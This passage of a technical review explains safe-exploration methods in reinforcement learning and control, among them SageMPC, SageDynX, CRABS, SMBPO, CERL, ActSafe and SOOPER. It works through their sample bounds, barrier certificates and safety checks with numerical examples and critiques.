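To turn the variance $\sigma^2$ into an amount of information, the proof uses the fact that $\ln(1 + x)/x$ falls as $x$ grows. With $x = \sigma^2/\nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the size of the noise, and a prior variance of at most 1, this gives

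$$\sigma^2 \leq \frac{\ln(1 + \sigma^2/\nu^2)}{\ln(1 + \nu^{-2})}$$

A single measurement provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \sigma^2/\nu^2)$ units of information. Combining the two inequalities, $\epsilon^2$ is at most $C\beta^2$ times that amount, with $C = 8/\ln(1 + \nu^{-2})$. Adding this up over $n$ measurements, and using the fact that together they can't provide more than the information capacity $\Gamma_n$, gives

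$$n\epsilon^2 \leq C\beta_n^2\,\Gamma_n \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{n}{\beta_n^2\,\Gamma_n} \leq \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}$$

(Prajapat and colleagues write $\beta$ for the square of the multiplier, so their version has no exponent.) For common kernels on a bounded region, $\beta_n^2\,\Gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, so the inequality fails beyond some number of measurements, and the agent must stop before then.

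The right-hand side matches the one in SafeMDP's theorem, except that it omits the number of reachable safe states, because here a single bound on information covers all measurements, whether or not the safe set grows between them. The argument seems to work on a grid too, since SafeMDP also measures only where the interval is wider than $\epsilon$. The argument doesn't require the agent to visit the most uncertain state, which matters when a car can't easily get there.

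With the numbers from earlier sections (noise and accuracy of 0.1, a norm bound of 2, $\delta = 0.05$ and a capacity of 20), the limit is about 54,000 measurements, compared with $10^8$ for the 2017 method with 1,000 state-action pairs. However, a capacity of 20 is too low for a real map, since measuring just three unrelated places 18,000 times each would already provide 21.6. The size of the map and the number of variables that affect safety therefore still matter, but through $\Gamma$, which depends on how much the safety function can vary and not on how finely the map is divided.

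### The boundary argument

The sample bound shows that exploration ends, but the agent might still have missed something. Prajapat and colleagues rule this out by looking at the boundary of the explored region.

Suppose the agent has stopped, and some state is reachable and returnable through the optimistic set but not through the pessimistic one. A continuous path leads from the terminal set to this state through the optimistic set. The path starts inside the explored region and ends outside it, so it must cross the boundary. At the crossing point, the lower bound on $g$ is exactly $h$, because otherwise the explored region would extend further. The upper bound is at least $h + \epsilon$, because the point is in the optimistic set. The interval is therefore at least $\epsilon$ wide, and the agent should have gone there to measure. This contradicts the assumption that it had stopped.

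With high probability, the agent can therefore reach and return from every state that it could reach and return from if $g$ had to exceed the threshold by $\epsilon$. The proof uses only the uncertainty at the boundary, so the agent can ignore most of the interior, even where its uncertainty is high.

The step about the crossing point needs an assumption, because the explored region could also end where the dynamics prevent the agent from going further and coming back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise. To learn about an obstacle ahead, it would have to approach the edge of the certified region, but it couldn't turn back from there. Their assumption excludes such systems, and also regions that narrow to a single point or a line.

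Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually qualify because they are locally controllable: small changes in the actions can steer them to any state near their planned path. The proof that locally controllable systems qualify assumes unlimited actions. Treating the steering angle as part of the state and its rate of change as the action allows a limit on the angle, but the rate must then be unlimited.

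### Exploring towards a goal and replanning on the way

An agent that only has to reach a particular place doesn't need to explore everything. In the goal-directed version, the agent considers the states where it could come to rest and picks the one closest to the goal, once using the optimistic set and once using the pessimistic set. If the pessimistic choice is at least as close to the goal as the optimistic one, the agent goes there and stops. Otherwise it measures at the certified state nearest to the optimistic choice, considering only states where the interval is still at least $\epsilon$ wide. GoOSE does something similar on a finite grid.

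The optimistic plan keeps the agent from getting stuck behind a large obstacle. An agent that simply went to the certified state nearest to the goal could get stuck there, because the way round may first lead away from the goal. If the direct route proves unsafe, the optimistic set shrinks and the next plan takes the car another way. Exploration takes a limited time, and afterwards the agent stays at a state at least as good as the best one it could be sure of finding. Its average loss compared with that best state therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the total time.

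The full SageMPC algorithm also no longer returns the agent to the terminal set after every measurement. It plans the next trajectory from the agent's current position and requires only that this trajectory could end in the terminal set. The previously planned return path remains available in the meantime. If the agent cannot reach an informative state from its current position, it returns to the terminal set and plans again from there. Prajapat and colleagues report that this rarely happened in practice.

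If the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is known, the agent can certify more states from the same data. It then needs to measure only at states it can certify from a neighbour's lower bound but not yet from their own.

### The unicycle and the car

Prajapat and colleagues compared three versions in simulation on a unicycle robot with five state variables (two for position, plus speed, heading and turning rate) and two continuous accelerations as actions. For each task, they generated 10 random maps and ran each version four times per map, for a total of 40 runs per version.

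All versions explored the whole safely reachable area without a violation. The version that replanned after each measurement finished sooner than the one that returned the robot home each time, and adding the true Lipschitz constant made it faster still. When the robot had a goal, all versions reached the best safe position, but the Lipschitz constant helped less because the robot was already measuring mostly near the boundary.

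The car was more demanding because it can't turn on the spot. It has four state variables, and its actions are steering angle and acceleration. Its terminal set contained every certified position with the car at rest, so it could often return to the set just by braking, and a plan of 25 steps was enough, compared with 80 for the unicycle. The car reached its goal through a field of scattered obstacles and around one large obstacle. In a third map the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best position it could reach without exploring the whole map.

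One iteration of the optimiser took 9.8 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor, with at most 20 iterations per plan. The longest planning time was 259 milliseconds, on the map with the large obstacle, where the car had collected 146 measurements. That is far fewer measurements than the tens of thousands that the bound allowed in the example above, although the settings differ.

These results show that the method can control realistic motion quickly enough to be useful. They are weaker evidence of its safety on real terrain. The safety functions were drawn at random from a Gaussian process, so they fitted the statistical model by construction. The confidence multiplier was fixed at $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, which leaves about a 4 per cent chance that the true value at a given state is below its lower bound. Even 40 independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a failure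 rate of about 7 per cent per run.

The implementation also departs from the theory by checking the safety bound only at the planned steps, whereas the theorem requires every moment of the trajectory to be safe. The car could therefore clip the corner of an obstacle between two steps. Closer steps or an extra margin would address this. Berkenkamp and colleagues needed such a margin between grid points in space, but a margin along one trajectory is much less demanding.

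The optimisation problem is also non-convex, so a solver may settle on a poor plan or fail to find one that exists. This doesn't endanger the car, which can always follow its last accepted plan. But it weakens the claim of complete exploration, because the proof assumes that no informative trajectory exists, while in practice the only evidence is that the solver didn't find one.

### Bounding the future with sampled dynamics

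SageMPC's assumption of exactly known dynamics is hard to drop because the bounds would then widen as they do in SafeMPC. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) reduce this widening by sampling complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process. Each sampled function is one consistent version of how the system might behave, so friction in a given state can't be high at one moment and low at the next. The agent simulates its plan under every sampled function and requires all the trajectories to be safe.

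The earlier paper by Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues had already planned this way, but without proving how many draws are enough. Suppose a single draw has at least a probability $p$ of being within $\epsilon$ of the true function everywhere. The chance that $N$ draws all miss is then at most $(1 - p)^N$, and it is below $\delta/2$ if

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

The other half of $\delta$ covers the chance that the bound on $p$ is wrong. With $\delta = 0.01$, the agent needs about 530 draws if $p$ is 0.01 and 5,300 if $p$ is 0.001. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $p$ falls steeply, and for the usual smooth kernels the bound on $N$ grows faster than any power of $1/\epsilon$. Calculating the bound on $N$ also requires the norm bound $B$, which is still as hard to know as before.

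The agent doesn't know which draw is the good one, so it puts a safety margin around all of them. If $\bar{w}$ is the largest possible disturbance and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the margin after $k$ steps is proportional to

$$(\epsilon + \bar{w})(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

This still widens with the horizon, but it starts from a small leftover error instead of the model's full uncertainty. During operation, the agent discards draws whose predictions are too far off. This also ensures that the planning problem stays solvable at every later step if it was solvable at the start.

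Prajapat and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated car changing lanes. They optimised a sequence of 51 actions for the true dynamics, then used 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws to compute the states it might lead to. $L$ was only 1.0016, so the margin grew to about 53 times that of a single step. More draws gave tighter bounds, and with enough of them the whole predicted region stayed on the track. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were extremely wide after 14 steps, and for longer horizons they became too large to compute.

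In another simulation, 70 draws were enough to swing a pendulum upright and keep it within its speed limit, at a nominal safety level of 99.9 per cent. However, one iteration of the optimiser took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, about seven times the pendulum's 15-millisecond time step, so the controller would be too slow for the real pendulum on that hardware. The number of draws also relied on an estimate of $p$ from simulation, so the 99.9 per cent is not strictly proven.

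### SageDynX: learning the dynamics on the way

Those simulations used data collected beforehand. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent collecting its own data will learn enough. Their method is for known constraints and unknown dynamics, the reverse of SageMPC's setting. The agent learns in one continuous run, whereas ActSafe, an earlier method for learning safe policies, has to reset the system between trials.

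Each plan must be safe and lead back to the terminal set under every version of the dynamics that the agent considers possible. It must also pass through a very uncertain state under at least one of them. The agent may not reach that state, because it doesn't know the true dynamics. If it gets close, it takes an informative measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, its model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from that part of the path are informative.

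To make this precise, Prajapat and colleagues use two tolerances. If the agent wants to be certain of a measurement where the uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_c$, it has to aim for a state where the uncertainty is at least

$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w\,(\epsilon_c + \bar{w})(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

where $H$ is the number of planned steps and $L_w$ limits how fast the uncertainty changes with the state. With $L = 1.1$, $L_w = 1$, 20 steps and a disturbance of at most 0.001, $\epsilon_d$ can't fall below about 0.057, however small $\epsilon_c$ is. Noise therefore limits how accurately the agent is guaranteed to learn the dynamics, and the limit gets worse with longer plans.

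The number of planning rounds has a bound of the same form as SageMPC's, again without grid cells:

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^2\,\Gamma_n} \leq \frac{8H}{\epsilon_c^2 \ln(1 + H\nu^{-2})}$$

The SageDynX algorithm adds a reward. It computes an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward and a pessimistic estimate of the reward from a plan known to be safe, and stops exploring when the two are close enough. It therefore doesn't have to learn the dynamics in places that don't matter for the task. The theorem guarantees a plan that, over a fixed number of steps, is nearly as good as the best safe plan the agent could reach by gradually changing the ones it already has. As with SafeOpt, the agent can't reach a better plan if every gradual change leading to it passes through an unsafe one.

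The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the terminal set to within $\epsilon_c$ and can steer between any two states there. Prajapat and colleagues report that the method converges quickly and remains safe in car racing and in drone flight with aerodynamic effects. As in the previous method, the practical version checks a finite number of sampled dynamics.

Neither SageMPC nor SageDynX covers the case where both the dynamics and the constraint must be learned, as with a rover whose wheels slip on unmapped ground. Even when only the dynamics are unknown, some researchers prefer to separate learning from safety. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) calls it intractable in practice to learn the dynamics and find a safe policy simultaneously. Its method draws one plausible model, plans an action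 with it, and then solves a separate problem to make that action safe. The learned model is linear in the action, so standard software can easily compute the correction, much like in the projection methods for known dynamics. This separation can reduce reward, because the best plan before the correction may not be the best one after it.

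## 2021 to 2026: continuous actions through safe policies and learned world models

An agent can train a neural network policy beforehand instead of planning a new trajectory at every step. The policy maps the current state to continuous actions almost instantly. The agent can run the policy inside a learned model to check whether it is safe before using it on the real system.

Two methods from 2021 try to keep the policy out of unsafe states altogether. Most later methods only limit the policy's expected cost over an episode. This is easier to compute and works with camera images, but it is a weaker form of safety.

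### Learning a barrier certificate along with the policy

In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), Luo and Ma aimed to train a policy without a single safety violation. They start from a safe policy that earns hardly any reward and from an engineer's definition of unsafe states, such as all positions in which a pendulum hangs below the horizontal. They have no prior model of the dynamics, so the agent must learn which other states inevitably lead to unsafe ones.

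A barrier certificate is a function $z$ that meets three conditions:

1. At the starting state $s_0$, $z(s_0) \geq 0$.
2. In every unsafe state, $z(s) < 0$.
3. If $z(s) \geq 0$, then $z$ is also at least zero in every next state that the learned model considers possible under the policy.

The system starts in the region where $z \geq 0$ and, if the model is right, never leaves it, so it never becomes unsafe. A barrier certificate requires less than the Lyapunov functions of 2017, because the system only has to stay in the region, not approach a goal. This suits tasks such as swinging a pole back and forth.

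Their algorithm, CRABS, builds the first two conditions into the formula for $z$:

$$z(s) = 1 - \ln\left(1 + e^{\phi(s) - \phi(s_0)}\right) - U(s)$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network, and $U$ is a hand-designed function that is close to zero in ordinary safe states and greater than 1 in unsafe ones. At the starting state the logarithm is about 0.69, so $z$ is about 0.31. In an unsafe state $z$ is negative whatever the network outputs, because the logarithm is always positive.

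Only the third condition needs training. A random search looks through many candidate states inside the certified region for those from which the policy might leave it. Training then raises $z$ at the next state or lowers it at the candidate, and lowering it can exclude the candidate from the region. An extra term penalizes shrinking the region between rounds. Policy training uses the same search to keep the policy certified while its reward improves.

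To collect data, the agent samples noisy versions of the policy's action and takes one that keeps $z$ at zero or above in all predicted next states. If it finds none, it takes the policy's own action. (The printed pseudocode compares $-z$ with 1 instead of 0, which would let the agent leave the certified region. This is probably left over from an earlier notation.)

The search avoids the grid of states that limited the 2017 method, but it also loses the proof that came with the grid, because a search can miss a way out of the region. The learned model is another weakness. Luo and Ma train several neural networks and treat their average predictions as the only possible next states. In a continuous space, the true next state will almost never match one of these few points exactly, so the third condition can hold for every prediction and still fail for the true next state.

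The CRABS experiments used four simulated tasks, each with a pendulum or a pole on a cart and two to four state variables. In three of the tasks, the best policy has to operate close to the safety limit. In one of these, the agent earns more reward the further it moves the cart from the centre, but must keep the pole within about 11 degrees of upright. CRABS caused no safety violations in four runs of each task. The four other algorithms needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum, and several hundred on some of the tasks. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, earned the highest reward on the two cart tasks.

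When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a handmade function, the agent violated the constraint many times and earned little reward. The learned certificate therefore captured more than the engineer's definition of unsafe states. Luo and Ma kept the tasks small because a model of a larger system needs far more data to predict long trajectories.

### Penalising accidents that the model foresees

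A car may be going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Hans and colleagues called such a state supercritical in 2008, and Thomas, Luo and Ma call it irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2021). They assume that an accident follows within $H$ steps of entering such a state. For a car, $H$ depends on how long it takes to stop.

Under this assumption, a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe. Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and that an unsafe state gives a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on. An agent that enters an irrecoverable state can collect the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for at most $H$ steps before the penalty starts. An agent that stays safe earns at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Staying safe is therefore always better if

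$$\frac{r_{\max}(1 - \gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1 - \gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1 - \gamma} \quad \text{or} \quad C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has to exceed the following values.

| Steps until the accident | Smallest sufficient penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 151 |

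The penalty grows exponentially with the horizon because the agent discounts distant accidents. The model's errors also build up more over a long horizon.

With a learned model, the agent can compute a pessimistic value by assuming the worst next state that the model considers possible:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

If the true next state is always among the possible ones, $Q$ never exceeds the true value. By the theorem, the best action under $Q$ is safe in any state where some action has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1 - \gamma)$. The agent may find no such action far from its data, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee safety.

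The practical algorithm, SMBPO, is less conservative. It averages over the models instead of taking the worst case, which seemed to hinder exploration. It collects its first data with random actions, so it isn't meant to be safe from the start. It then trains the policy on ten-step imagined trajectories.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, including a humanoid, which are far more complex than the pendulum and the cart. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than algorithms without a model, with a fraction of their violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning. CRABS avoided all violations on very small systems, while SMBPO handled larger ones but still caused some violations. Neither method handled a larger system without violations, which a robot would need.

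### Adding uncertainty to the cost

A fixed penalty for accidents doesn't account for how much the agent knows about the states where it predicts them. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ma, Shen and colleagues add a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost. If this penalty is at least as large as the possible error, any policy that meets the cost limit in the model also meets it in the real environment.

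Ma and colleagues prove this for finite states and actions, where the penalty depends on how often the agent has tried each action. This penalty is extremely cautious. With 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it is still about 36 per step after 1,000 trials of every action, although the maximum cost is 1. They acknowledge that there may be no policy that satisfies such a strict condition.

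For continuous problems, they therefore use a smaller penalty and adjust its weight after each episode, raising it if the true cost was above the limit and lowering it if the cost was below. This avoids needless caution, but the weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. They report fewer unsafe episodes than with model-free algorithms on tasks that include camera images, but they have no proof of safety for these tasks.

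*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) keeps the stricter requirement that every state be safe. Its agent predicts the worst violation on the trajectory ahead and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A positive value means a violation, and a negative value means a safety margin. Suppose the prediction is −0.3 and the agent must be 95 per cent sure of safety. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the upper bound is about −0.14 and the agent may go ahead. If it is 0.2, the upper bound is about 0.03 and a separate policy trained only for safety takes over. In the paper's experiments, this method greatly reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them.

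### What a limit on expected cost allows

An expected cost is convenient because the agent can estimate it by running a policy in the model many times and averaging, but a limit on it still permits occasional accidents. If costs can't be negative, a limit of zero makes the constraint strict again, because any costly outcome with positive probability would raise the expected cost above zero.

Judging a policy by its average over an episode also requires resetting the agent after every episode. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, a person may have to carry it back to the start or a controller has to drive it there. SafeMDP and SageMPC instead include the ability to return in their safety conditions.

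### A log barrier around the cost limit

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) presents CERL, an algorithm that trains a policy from camera images. Its simulator is a world model, a neural network that compresses the images and predicts how the compressed version will change. CERL trains several such models, estimates the policy's cost under each, and requires the highest estimate, $P(\pi)$, to stay below the limit $d$.

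To keep it there, the algorithm maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \ln(d - P(\pi))$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and $\eta$ a small positive weight. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of $\eta$, which would be right for a problem where the agent minimises the first term.)

For example, let $d = 25$ and $\eta = 1$, and suppose each extra unit of cost brings 0.5 units of reward. The logarithmic term penalises an extra unit of cost by $1/(25 - P)$, which is 0.1 at a cost of 15 and 1 at a cost of 24. The penalty equals the reward gain at a cost of 23, so the policy settles there, 2 below the limit. The optimiser also takes shorter steps near the limit so that no single update crosses it.

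The more common Lagrangian methods penalize a policy for exceeding the limit and increase the penalty until the policy complies. Policies before that point may be unsafe. The log barrier instead keeps every intermediate policy within the limit if the first one is safe, the functions are smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased. These assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice, according to As, Krause and Sukhija.

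The experiments tested CERL on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gym, in which a simulated robot has to avoid hazards. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. CERL's estimated cost stayed within the limit throughout. Constrained policy optimisation and LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a Lagrangian, took about 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes) to get below it. Costs were averaged over ten episodes after each round of training, and the results are medians over five runs, so they don't show some individual episodes that exceeded the limit.

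CERL searches for reward only among policies that it already classifies as safe. If the best policy lies outside this set, the agent has no incentive to gather the data needed to add that policy. SafeOpt's greedy variant had the same weakness in 2015.

### ActSafe: expanding a set of safe policies

*ActSafe*, by As and colleagues, adds the missing expansion of a safe set, as in SafeMDP, but its set contains policies instead of states.

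The dynamics are $s' = f(s, a) + w$, where $f$ is unknown and $w$ is random noise. States and actions are continuous. The agent knows the reward and the cost of each step, and each episode lasts $T$ steps. The theory relies on these assumptions:

- The dynamics $f$ and the cost have Lipschitz constants, and every policy under consideration is continuous.
- The noise follows a bell curve with a known size $\nu$.
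- Each component of $f$ has a norm of at most $B$, so a Gaussian process gives valid confidence intervals.
- The agent starts with at least one policy whose expected cost is within the limit.

After each episode, the agent keeps all versions of the dynamics that fit its confidence intervals. Let $P(\pi)$ be the highest expected cost of policy $\pi$ under any of them. The agent certifies a new policy $\pi$ if, for some already certified policy $\pi'$,

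$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \leq d$$

where $D$ bounds how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This has the same form as SafeMDP's certificate, with $D$ in place of the distance between states.

If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, then

$$D(\pi, \pi') = \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ \min(L_c \Delta_t,\ 2c_{\max}) + T c_{\max} \min\left(\frac{L_f \Delta_t}{\nu},\ 1\right) \right]$$

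The first term accounts for a difference in the cost of the step itself, and the second accounts for the different states that may follow, which could affect the cost of all later steps.

Such certificates cover only policies very similar to the one already certified. For example, a task might have episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise of 0.1. If the certified policy has a pessimistic cost of 10 and the limit is 25, the new policy's actions may differ from the certified policy's by no more than about 0.00015. With the same margin each time, changing a torque by 1 would take at least 6,700 rounds of certification.

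Less noise makes this worse. With random noise, two similar actions often lead to the same states. Without noise, the second term is at its maximum however small the difference between the actions is, and a policy that acts differently at every step can't pass in this example.

### Exploration first, then reward

In the first phase, the agent ignores reward. It picks the certified policy with the highest possible total uncertainty over the states visited, and plans with the version of the dynamics that gives this total. It runs the policy for one episode, updates the model and recomputes the safe set.

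After $n$ episodes, the agent switches to maximizing reward. In the theorem, it picks the certified policy with the highest reward under the worst plausible dynamics. The practical version is optimistic about reward, which it evaluates under the best plausible dynamics, but it still evaluates cost under the worst. It keeps collecting data in this phase, so it can discover if its optimism is mistaken.

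The theorem gives two guarantees that hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The expected cost is within the limit in every episode, and once $n$ is large enough, the chosen policy's expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best among policies that an agent could certify in $H$ rounds from the seed if it had to keep a margin of $\epsilon$ below the cost limit. According to As and colleagues, this is the first result for model-based learning in continuous spaces to combine safety with a bound on the number of episodes.

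The number of episodes has to satisfy

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^4\, \Gamma_n} \geq \frac{(H + 1)\, T^6 C^4 q\, \sigma_0^2}{\epsilon^2 \ln(1 + \sigma_0^2/\nu^2)} \quad \text{with} \quad C = \frac{(1 + \sqrt{q})\max(c_{\max}, r_{\max}, \sigma_0)}{\nu}$$

where $q$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_0$ the model's uncertainty before it has any data. The statement of the theorem leaves out the division by $\nu$ in $C$, but the proof uses it.

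The bound depends on $H$ rather than the number of grid cells, but $H$ has a similar effect because distant policies take more rounds to certify. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by at least 64. The bound is about $10^{22}$ episodes for 100-step episodes, two state variables, ten rounds, noise of 0.1, an accuracy of 1, a multiplier of 4 and a capacity of 20, with the remaining quantities set to 1. The theorem therefore shows that the agent will eventually learn enough, but we need the experiments to tell whether it does so in a useful time.

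### Why the practical version is still safe

Nobody can list all certified policies in a continuous space, so the practical version of ActSafe drops the comparison with neighbours and accepts any policy with $P(\pi) \leq d$. As and colleagues justify this by saying that all these policies belong to the theoretical safe set, which isn't true in general because a policy can be safe under every plausible model without resembling any previously certified policy.

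The conclusion about safety still holds, because if the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, the true cost can't exceed the highest plausible cost. The guarantee about reward doesn't carry over as easily. Early on, the model may be so uncertain that even the seed policy fails the direct test, leaving the agent with no policy to start with.

### Results with Gaussian processes and with images

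The first experiments used Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics of a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The pendulum had a speed limit and a cost limit of zero, so any speeding counted as a violation. The cart incurred costs when it moved too far from the centre, with a cost limit of 0.75 per episode. The agent explored for ten episodes and then planned for a reward it had not used before.

ActSafe incurred no safety costs while learning. A variant that used only the average prediction violated the constraints, and so did OPAX, a similar exploration algorithm without safety constraints. This is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty prevented the violations. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either. Unlike in the theory, the agent in the experiments estimated the worst case from a limited number of sampled trajectories and enforced the constraints with a large penalty.

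For camera images, the agent used several neural world models, the log barrier from CERL and a policy with 750,000 parameters. A world model with random initial weights can't predict which policies are safe, so As and colleagues let every algorithm collect data for 200,000 steps (200 episodes) without enforcing the safety limit. These episodes made up less than 5 per cent of the data, but a robot would need to collect them in a supervised setting or a simulator.

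After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the other algorithms on the Safety-Gym tasks, with slightly less reward than LAMBDA. Yarden As and colleagues don't claim zero violations on these tasks. In three harder versions, where the robot received little or no reward until it was close to its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once. It also earned much more reward than a greedy variant without the exploration phase. This supports the main change from CERL, since the greedy variant has no incentive to expand its safe set.

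When a Lagrangian method replaced the log barrier, the agent exceeded the limit, even with the same warm-up data. On a cart task, ActSafe learned enough from a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that the safety constraint helped by keeping the agent in a smaller region, where it reached rewarding states sooner.

They also replaced the warm-up with 300,000 steps in a simulator, then changed the robot's motor and the floor's friction. Without the log barrier and the allowance for uncertainty, the agent did not always adapt safely to these changes.

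### SOOPER: exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

ActSafe may earn very little reward during its first phase. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that explores and pursues reward together from the first episode. SOOPER starts with a conservative policy, the prior, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. The prior must meet the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that the agent's initial model allows. The theory also requires that, in every state, the prior's expected future cost be no higher than the best policy's, so the prior has to be cautious even in states it would not visit by itself.

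During an episode, the agent follows its new policy as long as it could still afford to hand control to the prior. Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost so far and $Q(s, a)$ a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ and following the prior afterwards. The agent takes the new policy's action if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s, a) < d$$

and follows the prior otherwise. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and $\gamma^t$ is 0.9. An action with an estimated cost of 5 gives $4 + 4.5 = 8.5$ and passes. An action with an estimated cost of 7 gives 10.3, so the prior takes over. García and Fernández's backup policy of 2014 took over after the agent had entered an unknown state, but SOOPER runs this check before the action.

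To make $Q$ pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. The theorem requires this penalty to be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, two state variables, noise of 0.1, a multiplier of 2 and a maximum cost of 1, the penalty is about 4,800 times the uncertainty, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 would add nearly five times the maximum cost to a step.

According to the theorem, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. But the check seems too weak to guarantee this when outcomes are random. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and an action leads with equal probability to a bad state, where the cost will be 18 whatever the agent does, or to a good state, where the prior incurs no cost. The expected cost is 9, so the action passes. If the agent reaches the good state, its cost so far is zero,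 so another action with an expected cost of 9 also passes. The overall expected cost is then $0.5 \times 18 + 0.5 \times 9 = 13.5$, which is above the limit.

Once the outcome turns out well, the check no longer counts the risk that the agent took. The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by dividing a risk allowance among the possible outcomes. SOOPER could do the same with its cost budget. The problem also disappears if outcomes hardly vary.

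### Learning to do better than the prior

SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model. An imagined trajectory ends when the check would switch to the prior, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would still collect. If the prior would collect 3 from that point and a route within the budget would collect 6, the agent learns to take that route. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior. Its training needs no separate safety constraint, so it can use standard actor-critic methods.

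A bonus for visiting uncertain states replaces ActSafe's exploration phase. The bonus helps the agent find reward and leads it to collect data that make the cost estimates less pessimistic, so the agent has to fall back on the prior less often.

Wendl and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. It grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the information capacity after about $N \ln N$ measurements. If $\Gamma$ were constant, running four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total loss and halve the bound on the average loss per episode. The bound guarantees that the average approaches zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of $N$, which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for rougher ones. The proof also assumes the safety theorem.

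In practice, SOOPER uses several neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. On five tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained priors in simulations with altered dynamics, then continued training on the original dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task and did at least as well as any other algorithm that met it. It also met the limit with a prior trained on two million recorded steps, and on a cart task where it saw only small greyscale images. For most of these results, Wendl and colleagues estimated expected cost by averaging over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the limit.

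### A race car that learns on the track

The most realistic test used a small remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller made 60 decisions per second, with delays in both the steering and the position measurements. The prior came from a physics-based simulator of the car, and SOOPER then learned from the car's own drives.

Wendl and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds. The final policy earned about twice the prior's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is stronger evidence than another simulation, because the delays and friction came from a real car rather than a model the researchers had written. But it covers only one car and one course. Even if the true expected cost stayed within the limit in all five runs, the failure rate could still be up to about 45 per cent per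 run at the 95 per cent confidence level.

The car also started each episode from a new initial state. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems, learning from a single uninterrupted run and handling constraints on particular states instead of on the expected cost. SageDynX addresses both for systems with known constraints, but it must plan new trajectories while it runs, whereas SOOPER's trained policy only has to compute an action and check its cost.
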